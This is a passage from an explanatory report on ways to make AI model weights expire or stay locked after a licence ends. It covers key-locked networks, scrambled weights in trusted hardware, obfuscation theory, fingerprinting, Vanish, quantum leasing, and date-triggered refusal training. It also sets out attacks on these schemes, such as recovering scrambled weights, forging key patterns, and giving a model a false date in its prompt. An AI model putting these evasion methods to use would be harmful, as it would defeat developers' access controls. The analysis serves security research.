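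An earlier method, M-LOCK, used a small, visible pattern of bright pixels on each authorised picture as the key. In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021), Ren, Wu and colleagues trained one set of weights to behave normally when the pattern was present and misleadingly when it was absent. They had considered training separate normal and misleading networks, with a third to choose between them, but a thief could have kept only the normal one. Without the pattern, accuracy was mostly close to guessing or below it, but one version of the training left it at 46% to 49% on German traffic signs.

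*SpikeTimer* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a key with "time-dependent authorization" for spiking neural networks, which process a recording as a sequence of brief pulses. "Time" here refers to steps in the input rather than calendar dates, so a key that works today would work equally well in ten years. The experiments divide each recording into 16 time steps, and the user has to insert a token, a small pattern of pulses, in the right part of the sequence. On a set of digit recordings, the network was about 99% accurate with the token in the right place, but only around 9% accurate when the token was missing, in the wrong place or present throughout.

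### Making the key lapse

None of these locks contains a date, so a developer who wants the weights to expire has to take the key away, and a saved copy of the key defeats that, just as it does with an encrypted file. The developer could instead issue a file locked with a new key each month. This would stop someone who steals February's file but has only January's key, but a customer who keeps both January's file and its key could go on using them because they still match.

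In KeyObf, Song and colleagues give each customer a different user key, but every customer's credential decrypts to the same list of factors, and everyone gets the same model file. If the developer refuses to renew one customer's credential, the factors that customer has already seen still work, and they would also work for anyone else with the file. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users do not share their keys, and leave revocation and time limits to future work.

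A developer using AuthNet could go further and never hand over the key. The customer would send each picture to the developer's server, which would apply the pattern and return the picture for the customer's own copy of the model to classify. The server would stop doing this when the licence ended. Having to send every picture off-site removes much of the benefit of a local model, but the developer would actually be withholding something the model needs.

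An attacker can learn something about the key from the returned pictures. Cai and colleagues tested an attacker who had 100 pictures, each with and without the pattern. Estimating the pattern from these pairs raised accuracy to 42.29% on VGG13 and 48.28% on AlexNet. When the developer added noise to the keyed pictures, accuracy fell to 28.90% and 42.85%, and 500 pairs were not clearly better than 100. The attack was only partly successful, but it was also very simple.

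### Retraining without the key

A thief who has never had a valid key can try to make a substitute. Cai and colleagues gave an attacker the AuthNet weights and some labelled training pictures, which the attacker used to search by computer for a pattern that made the model answer correctly. With 10% of the training data (5,000 pictures), the pattern reached 70.93% accuracy on VGG13, compared with 86.95% for the real key. With 2% of the data, it reached 66.54% on ResNet50, compared with 74.54% for the real key. To come within ten points of the original accuracy, the attacker needed at least half the training data, which Cai and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

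This may be enough protection for a company selling the best classifier on the market, since thieves get a clearly worse one. It would not be enough for a developer that wants a dangerous model to stop working, because a model at 71% is much closer to working than to being disabled.

In that test the attacker left the weights unchanged. Cai and colleagues also let an attacker retrain all the weights, but on other sets of pictures. One was STL10, which has 5,000 labelled training pictures and shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. After this retraining, the models scored 42.57% and 48.74% on CIFAR-10 without the key, which Cai and colleagues count as a failed attack. But the same models scored 71.14% and 79.85% on STL10, so a holder could have used them to tell ships from horses, for example. It isn't clear how much of this accuracy came from the locked weights, since a new network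 would also learn something from 5,000 pictures.

Yang and colleagues report that SpikeTimer resists fine-tuning, and argue that it must, because the network has not learned to classify inputs that lack the token. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because the weights used to recognise a gesture when the token is present are still in the file, and retraining may only have to connect them to ordinary inputs. How well that works has to be tested, as it does for language models trained to need a password.

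A developer might respond by making the weights fragile. MimosaNet, which Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth described in 2019, rewrites a trained network into one that gives the same answers but is extremely sensitive to changes in its weights. For example, two weights of 1,000,002 and −1,000,000 that multiply the same input have the same effect as a single weight of 2. If fine-tuning changes the larger one by a tenth of a percent, the combined weight changes by about 1,000, which ruins the output.

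Fragility may discourage a thief from adapting a model, but it doesn't make the model expire. An exact copy works perfectly without a key, indefinitely. A holder who needs a less fragile version can also train another network on the model's outputs.

### Keeping a few weights back

A developer can leave some weights out of the file and supply them only to paying customers, instead of scrambling the whole file. This is sometimes called dynamic licensing. The missing part can be tiny. Zhou and colleagues describe NNSplitter, a scheme that alters about 0.002% of a model's weights and keeps the original values in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the same proportion would be 1.4 million weights, or about 3 megabytes at two bytes each, not counting the list of their positions.

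A small secret is convenient to protect and renew, but it is also quick to steal. A customer who could read those 3 megabytes could copy them in a fraction of a second, while copying the full model would take 19 minutes. A holder might also be able to do without the missing weights. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack on schemes that disturb only scattered weights. The attack exploits the disturbed model's close resemblance to a public one.

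### Scrambled weights and a small protected part

The more promising designs let the customer use the secret without holding it. Running the whole model inside a trusted execution environment would do this, but on phones and laptops these environments have little memory and cannot use the graphics processor. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the scrambled weights in ordinary memory, where the graphics processor can work on them quickly, and keeps only the means of unscrambling the results in the trusted environment.

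Suppose, for simplicity, that the input and the weight are single numbers, 3 and 2, so the right answer is 6. The protected part picks two secret numbers, 5 and 7, and stores the weight in ordinary memory as 2 × 7 ÷ 5 = 2.8. When the user submits the input, the protected part multiplies it by 5 and passes 15 to the graphics processor, which computes 15 × 2.8 = 42. The protected part then divides 42 by 7 to get 6. The graphics processor does the multiplication without the real weight ever appearing in ordinary memory.

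Amulet does this with matrices, or tables of numbers. If *X* is the input, *W* the weights, and *P*, *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ are secret random matrices, then

(*PXQ*₀)(*Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁) = *P*(*XW*)*Q*₁.

The first bracket is the scrambled input and the second is the scrambled weights. *Q*₀ and its inverse cancel, which leaves the correct result *XW* in scrambled form. The next layer's weights begin with the inverse of *Q*₁, so the calculation can continue without unscrambling anything. Steps that are not simple multiplication need extra rearrangement, but the data still enters the protected part only twice per query, at the start and at the end.

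Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on networks from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, an early language model that is very small by today's standards. The networks took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer with Amulet as without protection, but were still eight to nine times faster than when run entirely in the protected part. Mao and colleagues also prove that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. Amulet does not protect against attacks that learn only from the model's answers.

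This arrangement suits expiry better than Deep-Lock or AuthNet because the protected part could erase its secret matrices when the licence ends, leaving the customer with a file of scrambled numbers and no saved key. This works only if the hardware keeps its secrets protected and has the correct date, and if nobody can unscramble the file without the matrices.

### Recovering the scrambled weights

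Designs of this kind have a poor record on the last point. Several earlier ones, including ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, relied largely on permuting the weights and multiplying them by secret factors. A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Multiplying the column (3, 1) by a secret factor of 4 gives (12, 4), a longer arrow pointing the same way. Permuting the columns changes their order but not their directions.

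This matters because many commercial models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and fine-tuning usually changes the directions only slightly. Zhou and colleagues summarise an attack called ArrowMatch, which compares the scrambled columns with those of the public model to work out their original positions. ArrowMatch's developers also proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which adds another mask to hide the directions.

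*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then presented an attack on ArrowCloak. The paper found gaps in the original argument that the scheme is hard to break, and reconstructed the protected weights from the scrambled weights, the public model the developer started from, and public information about the architecture. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacked a system similar to TransLinkGuard that saves time by reusing a fixed set of random masks, and recovered all of the model's weights.

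Attackers can't compare a model's weights with a public model's if the developer trained it from scratch and never published a close relative. Amulet's matrices also mix the weights much more thoroughly than permutation and scaling do, so the earlier attacks don't carry over directly. But ArrowCloak also came with a security argument, and it failed fairly soon. Cryptographers hold proofs about obfuscation to much stricter standards, and few practical schemes for scrambling weights come near them.

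The two attacks from 2026 also differ in whether they can be carried out after a licence ends. The attack on the system with reused masks sends queries to the protected part, so a customer would have to carry it out while the licence was still valid. The attack on ArrowCloak needs no queries, so a customer whose licence had ended could still run it on the scrambled file left on the disk, even if the protected part had erased its secrets on time. The scrambling therefore has to withstand any attack discovered while the model is still worth using.

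## What cryptography can promise

The evidence that the scrambling schemes in the last section are secure comes only from the attacks people have tried on them. Cryptographers normally want a precise definition of security and a proof that breaking a scheme would mean solving a problem that has resisted attack for years. The ideal for expiry would be a program that mixes the model and its date check so thoroughly that no one with a copy can separate them. Making such a program is a problem in obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its inner workings are hard to recover.

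### The ideal black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of work they first presented in 2001, defined what an ideal obfuscator would do. It turns a program *C* into a program *O*(*C*) that gives the same outputs and isn't drastically larger or slower. *O*(*C*) must also be a "virtual black box", so that anything an attacker can efficiently work out by reading it, they could also have worked out just by running *C*. For every efficient attacker *A* there has to be an efficient simulator *S* such that

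| Pr[*A* answers 1 after reading *O*(*C*)] − Pr[*S* answers 1 after only running *C*] | ≤ ε,

where the answer is a yes or no about some property of *C*, and ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as *C* gets bigger. A customer with a model in this form would be no better placed than the user of a remote service, who can send prompts but can't look inside.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The idea of the proof needs two small programs that contain the same two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*:

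- Program *C* returns *b* if its input is *a*, and zero otherwise.
- Program *D* takes another program as its input and runs it on *a*. It returns 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only run *C* and *D* learns practically nothing. If the secrets are 128 bits long, each guess has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being *a*, so *C* looks like a program that always returns zero. But someone who has code for *C*, however badly scrambled, can feed that code to *D*. The scrambled *C* still returns *b* when given *a*, so *D* returns 1. Given a program that always returns zero, *D* would almost certainly return 0. Someone with the code can therefore learn something that they would practically never learn by only running the programs, and no obfuscator can prevent this without changing what *C* does.

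Barak and colleagues extended the result to a single program by joining *C* and *D* with a switch, so that an attacker can feed one half to the other. This works directly for programs that accept inputs of any length. Programs with a fixed input length needed a further construction, because the obfuscated half may be too long for the other half to accept.

Restricting the task to neural networks doesn't obviously avoid the problem. Assuming that factoring large numbers is hard, Barak and colleagues found a counterexample among constant-depth threshold circuits. These have a fixed number of layers, and each unit switches on when enough of its inputs are on, much like early artificial neurons. The researchers also ruled out obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately.

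However, Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and it is hard to see a language model behaving like *C* and *D*. Their proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but leaves open whether some useful class of programs can be obfuscated. It also doesn't rule out weaker definitions of obfuscation, and one that they suggested has proved achievable.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

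With indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), if two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program might compute (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) and the other *x*² − *y*², padded to the same length.

The definition of iO doesn't mention hiding a secret, so if every program for some task displays the secret, iO may display it too. But *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes that Goldwasser and Rothblum showed efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation. Roughly, an obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. So if any way of writing the model and its date check conceals the weights, iO conceals them as well.

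For years, every proposed iO scheme depended on new assumptions that its inventors had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that iO exists for all programs of polynomial size if four older problems are hard enough:

- **LWE:** find secret numbers from many linear equations, each of which has a small error.
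- **LPN over large fields:** do the same when most equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- **SXDH:** tell certain products of secret exponents from random values, in a kind of algebraic group that cryptographers already use widely.
- **A simple pseudorandom generator:** tell a long string from random bits when a short random seed produced it and each bit of the string depends on only a few bits of the seed.

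"Hard enough" means that attackers fail even with somewhat less than exponential running time. Cryptographers had already studied all four problems for reasons unrelated to obfuscation, which makes the result much more trustworthy than its predecessors. In principle, the result covers a large neural network with a date check, which is also a finite program.

### The cost of a proof

In practice nobody can obfuscate anything close to a neural network this way. Apon, Huang and colleagues tried an early scheme on a program that recognises one secret 16-bit input (*Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, 2014). Obfuscation took about 7 hours on a 32-core machine and produced a 31-gigabyte program that took about 3 hours to process each input. A plain table of the answers for all 65,536 possible inputs would fit in 8 kilobytes.

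Theory has improved considerably since then. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reviews how the size of the obfuscated program grows with the size *s* of the original, written as a logical formula. In one line of schemes it grew as *s* to the power 10.92, and later as *s*⁵. If *s* were 70 billion, one step for each parameter of the example model used earlier, *s*⁵ would be about 10⁵⁴. In newer schemes, the obfuscated program grows almost in proportion to the size of the original and the length of a proof that two versions of it are equivalent. In the most recent schemes, it grows only with the size of the program's secret part. For a model, though, the secret part is the weights, so there would still be 140 gigabytes to obfuscate.

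Growth rates also leave out constant factors, which are enormous. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replaced one slow step in earlier schemes with simple matrix products. They estimate that the step now runs at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the obfuscated program's total running time, but they write that iO "remains far from practical". If the improved step took a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than 30 quadrillion years. The estimate is for a standard cryptographic function, and nobody seems to have published one for a whole neural network.

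Suegami is on an Ethereum Foundation team trying to build usable iO. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating a program with at least 64 bits of input by the third quarter of 2026. A 1,000-character prompt has about 8,000 bits. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a write-up of a podcast interview with the team, also describes truly practical iO as a long way off.

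In a comment under *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, the cryptographer Chris Peikert said he expected obfuscation to speed up much as fully homomorphic encryption had. That technique, which allows computation on encrypted data, became many orders of magnitude faster within a decade of its invention. But faster obfuscation would not solve every problem with expiry.

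### The replay argument

Suppose that perfect obfuscation were free. A developer packs a model and a date check into one program, which nobody can take apart, and gives it to a customer whose machine has no outside connection. The customer can still run the model after the end date:

1. A program can't sense what day it is. The date has to come in as an input, and the customer controls the inputs, so in 2030 they can supply a date from 2026. Changing a computer's clock is the everyday version of this.
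2. The developer could make the program insist on a time stamp with a trusted server's digital signature. The customer can't forge one for an earlier date, but they can save a genuine stamp from June 2026. Checking a signature is a calculation, and the same stamp passes the same check in 2030.
3. The developer could require the stamp to include a fresh random number chosen by the program. An offline program has to get its randomness from the customer's machine, so the customer can supply the same random number as before, and the old stamp fits it.
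4. The developer could have the program record the latest date it has seen, or the stamps it has already accepted. The customer can keep a copy of the program from before it made the record, and go back to that copy.

All four steps rely on the fact that a copy of a program with the same inputs and memory does the same thing again. An obfuscated program has to give the same outputs as the original, so obfuscation can't change this. It can hide how the program works, but it gives the program no way to measure how much time has passed.

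The argument holds only if the customer controls every input, can copy everything the program remembers, and has a saved permission that also covers new prompts. Cryptographers have tried to remove each of these conditions.

### Programs that run once

A limit on the number of runs raises the same difficulty as a limit on the date. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed programs that accept one input of the user's choice and then become useless. They note that software alone can't do this, because anyone can copy software and run it again. Their solution adds a very simple hardware device that the user can't copy or reset.

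Each device, a one-time memory, stores two keys. When the user gives it a bit, 0 or 1, it releases the matching key and never releases the other. The software part of the one-time program is a "garbled" version of the calculation, in which a random-looking key replaces every intermediate value. To run it, the user needs one key for each bit of the input. Someone who enters the three-bit input 101 gets the second, first and second keys from three devices, which are enough to compute the answer for 101 but not for any other input. A copy of the garbled software can't be run on another input either, because it needs at least one key that the user can no longer get.

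Goldwasser and colleagues deliberately kept their hardware assumptions small. They assumed that memory the device has never read doesn't leak, and that nobody can tamper with the one bit that records whether the device has been used. They considered a fully shielded processor, which is closer to today's trusted execution environments, but thought it too complex for this job and more likely to leak its secrets.

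Fourteen years later the devices still didn't exist, according to a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, also called *One-Time Programs* (2022). The post describes an attempt to use the hardware already in phones and cloud services instead. Even if the devices existed, a prompt of 8,000 bits would use up at least 8,000 of them.

One-time programs also limit the number of runs, not how long the user has to use them. The user can choose the input at any time, so a customer with a hundred unused runs in December 2026 could save them for 2036. A limit on runs would suit a developer that sells a model by the query, but it wouldn't retire a model that had turned out to be dangerous.

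### Permission for each input

A saved time stamp is useful to the customer because it works with any prompt. If each permission covered only one prompt, a saved permission would let the customer repeat an old question but not ask a new one. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. The title stands for open-access (anyone may download and run the model), monetizable (the owner earns money from its use) and loyal (the model works properly only for uses the owner has approved).

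An OML model takes two inputs, a prompt *x* and a permission *p*. A query goes as follows:

1. The user's machine computes *h*(*x*), a short value tied to the prompt, and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, they use a secret key to compute a permission from *h*(*x*), much like a digital signature, and send it back.
3. The user runs the model on *x* with the permission. The answer should be almost as good as the original model's.
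4. With a missing or invalid permission, the answer should be clearly worse.

The definition sets numerical thresholds for "almost as good" and "clearly worse", and limits how much slower the model may become. Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and change every parameter and every step of the computation, and who has obtained up to *N* genuine permissions. The attacker wins by producing a separate model that answers new prompts well without permission, or by forging a permission for a new prompt.

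An attacker who has the weights can delete a signature check that runs before the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check built into the model so that removing it would destroy what the model has learned. They state a theorem that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for the model and nobody can forge the permissions. The signature would then be a withheld part rather than a stop rule, because a holder without it would have no working model to run.

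Expiry is simple in such a system because the owner only has to stop signing. The expiry date depends on the owner's clock, and after it no copy of the model can answer a new prompt. This is the only arrangement in this section that would still work against the general public after a leak. A customer who knew the end was coming could collect permissions in advance for prompts they expected to need, but the owner could limit this by rationing permissions.

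The drawback is that every query requires contact with the owner. The prompt can stay private if *h*(*x*) conceals it, which is the main advantage over sending prompts to a remote service. But this privacy conflicts with the "loyal" part of OML, because an owner who sees only *h*(*x*) can check who is asking and how often, but can't tell whether a prompt is about cooking or weapons.

Permissions also give the attacker material to learn from, since each one produces a genuine answer. Another of the paper's theorems concerns the number of random authorised answers that suffice to learn a substitute with an average squared error of at most ε. It is proportional to

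(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where *d* measures the complexity of the family of possible models and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the attacker will tolerate twice the error, a quarter as many answers will do. Cheng and colleagues conclude that owners have to cap the number of permissions. A cap based on this formula doesn't guarantee safety, however, because a real attacker can start from another trained model and may need far fewer answers.

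Because iO is not practical, Cheng and colleagues consider several substitutes. Ordinary code scrambling takes little computation but has no proof of security, and trusted execution environments require trust in the chip maker. Fully homomorphic encryption comes closest to provable security. The owner publishes the weights in encrypted form, the user computes an encrypted answer, and only the owner can decrypt it. A saved copy is useless once the owner stops decrypting. The owner must check that anything they decrypt is an answer and not part of the encrypted model.

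Cheng and colleagues say the slowdown is often 1,000 to 100,000 times, which they consider infeasible for full-scale language models today. A reply that normally takes ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days.

### Fingerprints and penalties

OML 1.0, the version that was actually built, does much less. The owner fine-tunes the model to answer certain secret prompts with particular secret responses, and these pairs serve as fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and promises to report every use to a central platform. Inspectors posing as ordinary users then send the secret prompts to the company's public service. If the service gives the secret response and the platform has no record of permission for that query, the company loses its deposit.

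If a host fails to report a fraction *q* of its queries, the chance that *n* independent fingerprint checks catch it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If it reports nine queries in ten, 50 checks have about a 99.5% chance of catching it. After a licence expires, every query is unauthorised, so a single working fingerprint should be enough to catch the host.

Cheng and colleagues added about 1,000 fingerprints to a model with 7 billion parameters and found almost no loss of accuracy. In models with up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. That seems enough to catch a host who isn't trying to remove them.

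They call this "next-day security", a fair description because the penalty comes after the unauthorised use. The model runs just as well after the end date. A thief has no deposit to lose, and someone who runs the model privately never receives an inspector's prompt. OML 1.0 can therefore help enforce a licence against companies that serve the public, but it isn't an expiry mechanism for a leaked copy. Six of the paper's twelve authors list an affiliation with the Sentient Foundation, which promotes this way of distributing models, so outside tests of the claim that OML 1.0 is "deployable today" would be welcome.

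### Vanish and the disappearing key

A much older project tried to make data expire without a trusted company or special hardware. In *Vanish* (2009), Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues presented a system for emails and files that become unreadable after a set time, even if copies remain on servers and backup disks. The sender's program does the following:

1. It encrypts the message with a random key.
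2. It splits the key into, say, ten shares, any seven of which are enough to rebuild it. Six shares reveal nothing about the key.
3. It scatters the shares among the computers of a public file-sharing network with over a million members, and deletes its own copy of the key.
4. It attaches to the message the information needed to find the shares.

The network, Vuze, automatically deleted stored data after eight hours. Until then, the recipient's program could collect seven shares and decrypt the message. After that, neither the sender nor a court could recover the shares.

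Geambasu and colleagues wanted to make messages unreadable to anyone who obtains them after they expire, such as a lawyer who demands old emails during a divorce. An attacker who didn't know in advance which message would matter would have to continuously record the shares of everyone's keys, which the researchers estimated would cost about $860,000 a year.

*Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) showed that attacking Vanish would cost about $5,900. Computers on the Vuze network regularly copied their data to their neighbours, including any that had just joined. A few rented machines that kept rejoining under new identities could therefore see most of the network's contents within eight hours and save anything that looked like a key share. This attack could recover more than 99% of Vanish messages.

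Splitting the key helped less than one might expect. If seven of ten shares are needed to rebuild the key, an attacker with a 50% chance of catching each share recovers about 17% of messages. At 80% the attacker recovers 88% of messages, and at 90% almost 99%. Geambasu and colleagues had assumed that recovery would rise linearly with the proportion of shares caught. They responded to the attack with a software update and a report on possible defences. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that such defences could make an open network strongly secure, and noted that a private network would bring back the trusted party that Vanish was meant to avoid.

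Even on a perfectly secure network, Vanish would protect model weights only against someone who first tries to read them after the key shares have expired. A developer could use the same idea to keep an encrypted model on a forgotten backup disk unreadable. But a customer who wants to keep the model has access from the start, and can save the key or the decrypted weights while the shares still exist.

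### Leasing a program that can't be copied

The replay argument assumes that the customer can copy the program, and quantum physics offers a way to remove that assumption. The no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy protection, in which a vendor would encode a program in such a state so that the buyer could run it but not make a second working copy. In 2020 the cryptographers Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa described a related idea, secure software leasing, in which the customer returns the program when the lease ends.

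In a leasing scheme, the vendor encodes the program in a quantum state, which the customer runs on a quantum computer. A run barely disturbs the state if its answer is practically certain, so the customer can use the program many times. At the end, the customer returns the state and the vendor tests it. If it passes, the vendor can be confident that the customer hasn't kept a working version. Returning an ordinary file can't provide this assurance, because the customer may have copied it first.

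The customer still has to choose to return the program. If they refuse, the vendor can keep a deposit, but the program keeps working. Ananth and La Placa's original definition also rules out a leftover copy only if it works with the vendor's official procedure for running the program. Full copy protection also rules out copies that work with any other procedure.

Neither idea can protect a program that its user can reconstruct from its answers, because the user could write down an ordinary copy during the lease. Ananth and La Placa also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some programs that are hard to reconstruct can't be leased securely either. Their counterexample is contrived, in the spirit of Barak and colleagues'. The known constructions mostly cover narrow families, such as programs that check a secret password and certain cryptographic functions, and many of them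 also need iO. *Towards Unclonable Cryptography in the Plain Model* (2023) and *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography* (2023), two papers on this kind of quantum cryptography, both include iO among their basic tools.

A leased language model would therefore need practical obfuscation of the whole network and a proof that covers programs like it. The customer would also need a quantum computer that could run a model with billions of parameters and keep the program's state intact for the length of the lease, which is far beyond any existing machine.

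## Training a model to stop working after a date

Quantum leasing is not currently feasible, but a developer can already train an ordinary model to refuse, or to answer badly, after a certain date. Changing the program that loads the model would not remove this rule. The rule works only if the model responds to the real date and the rule survives any further training by whoever holds the weights.

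### Where the date could come from

A model has no clock, so it can get the date only from its training text or its input. The training text contains many clues about the present, but it ends at the training cutoff, before the model's release. The input can be current. Many chat programs put today's date in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's text.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, examines both sources using two tasks.

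The associative task never asks for the year. The researchers give the model the opening of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and read off the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. They repeat this for every year in a range. The associative year is the first year *y* for which

*p*ᵧ(past) < *p*ᵧ(present or future).

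Suppose a model puts 70% of this probability on the past tense for 2022, 55% for 2023 and 40% for 2024. Its associative year is then 2024.

The declarative task uses prompts that explicitly request the year, such as a prompt for a story about the current year that opens by stating it. The declarative year is the average answer to ten such prompts.

The researchers ran the associative task on 13 base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not trained as assistants. The models had between 1 and 20 billion parameters and came from families such as Pythia, OLMo and Llama. On average, the associative year was off by 0.85 years from the training cutoff. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts text from different periods, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

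The OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI show where the associative year comes from. Their main training has two stages with different collections of text. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the associative year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. It then stayed about the same while the model was trained to act as an assistant.

The declarative year develops differently. Before the assistant training, OLMo2-1B's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, it answered all ten with 2023, the most common year in the example conversations used for that training. To check that the examples were responsible, the researchers shifted every year in them by a fixed amount and trained new versions of the model. When they added 200 years, the model gave the current year as 2223.

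Models can also misstate when their own training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' figures with the models' answers. Anthropic gives August 2023 as the cutoff for Claude 3 Opus, but the model's answer was 2021. Two Amazon models with the same release date, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, gave cutoffs two years apart. A developer could hardly base a licence's expiry on answers like these, so the model would need to get the current date from its input.

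### Setting the date in the prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether a system prompt could change the two years. They wrote "The current year is" followed by a target year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned one version of OLMo2-1B with a dated system prompt so that the model would learn to use it. This version gave the target year exactly in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of 0.45 years, but its associative year matched the target in only 1.7%.

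The researchers also tried a version without that preparation, the larger OLMo2-7B, and nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Stated year matched the target | Verb-tense year matched the target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, trained with a dated prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, without that training | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
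| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Size alone evidently doesn't make it easier to set the year a model states, since Gemma 3 12B did much better than Gemma 3 27B. But several models followed the prompt perfectly, and the two versions of OLMo2-1B suggest that developers can train for this behaviour.

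A trained expiry date is easy to evade because the person who runs a copy also writes its system prompt. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse from 2027 onwards. The rule works for honest users only if the model accepts the year given in the prompt. In 2036, someone with a copy can write "2026" in the prompt, and the model will accept that too. Any training that makes the model follow the date more reliably also makes it easier to deceive. The replay argument therefore applies here too, and the attack requires no skill.

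The holder could also leave the date out of the prompt. After assistant training, the OLMo2 models gave a year close to their training cutoff when the prompt didn't indicate a different one. A model with a cutoff in 2025 and a deadline at the end of 2026 would probably behave as if its licence were still valid. The developer could instead train the model to refuse unless the prompt contains a date before the deadline, but the holder can add such a date to the prompt.

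The associative year has the advantage that a prompt barely changes it. Across all 351 targets, the associative years of the two OLMo2-1B versions stayed between 2019 and 2030. But it also doesn't change as time passes, because it reflects the text the model learned from. If it is 2025 when the developer releases the weights, it will still be 2025 when someone runs them in 2036, so an expiry rule that depended on it would apply from the first day or never.

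Someone with the weights can also change the associative year. In the Stanford study, editing a few layers of OLMo2-1B moved the associative year to within six years of the target in all eight tests, and exactly to the target in five. The stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The two years seem to depend on different mechanisms, which is why the researchers doubt that language models have a single, consistent notion of the current year.

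### Clues in the conversation

A model's input can also reveal the date. If someone uses a model in 2030 to answer emails and search the web, its input will contain messages dated 2030, recent news and the version numbers of new software. A developer could train the model to stop when such clues show that the deadline has passed. Removing all the clues would be a nuisance for whoever holds the weights, and doing so might make the model useless for some kinds of work.

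But text often contains dates other than today's. Novels, pension forecasts, building leases and climate projections can all mention future dates, and a customer may ask about any of them in the first week of a licence. The model would have to distinguish text about 2030 from text written in 2030, and it would sometimes get this wrong.

Even a low error rate can stop many legitimate conversations. If customers with valid licences hold a million conversations a day with copies of the model, and it misclassifies 0.1% of them as taking place after the deadline, it would wrongly stop 1,000 a day. At the same error rate, an office worker who starts 20 conversations on each of 250 working days would have about five of those 5,000 conversations wrongly stopped each year. The chance of getting through the year without a false stop would be below 1%.

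The developer could require two clues before the model stops. If each clue misled the model in 0.1% of conversations, and the errors were independent, both would mislead it in one conversation in a million, reducing the 1,000 false stops a day to one. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because a novel set in 2031 is likely to contain many references to that time. The model would also fail to stop in more of the conversations that take place after the deadline.

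A language model normally retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding program saves it and feeds it back in. If the model stops because of a dated email, the holder can start again without the email. The rule may make an expired copy annoying enough to use that it could persuade an undecided customer to renew, but it's a weak obstacle for someone with a specific task and some patience.

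### Training in a limit

Suppose, however, that the developer had solved the problem of the date. The rule itself would still be only a pattern in the weights, and the holder can change those. To put the rule there in the first place, the developer could fine-tune the finished model roughly as follows:

1. Collect a large number of prompts with good answers.
2. Make two versions of each prompt, one with a date before the deadline and one with a date after it.
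3. Pair the earlier version with the good answer and the later version with a refusal or a poor answer.
4. Train the model on both. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly, so that the desired answer becomes more probable.

Half of these examples train the model to keep answering well, so the weights must retain everything needed for a good answer. The training only has to add something that makes the output depend on the date. An expiry rule can't avoid this, because the customer is paying for a model that works on 31 December and the file contains the same weights on 1 January.

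Fine-tuning tends to leave a model's existing abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of what the model can already do. An ability that fine-tuning seems to have removed comes back after a little more training on a related task.

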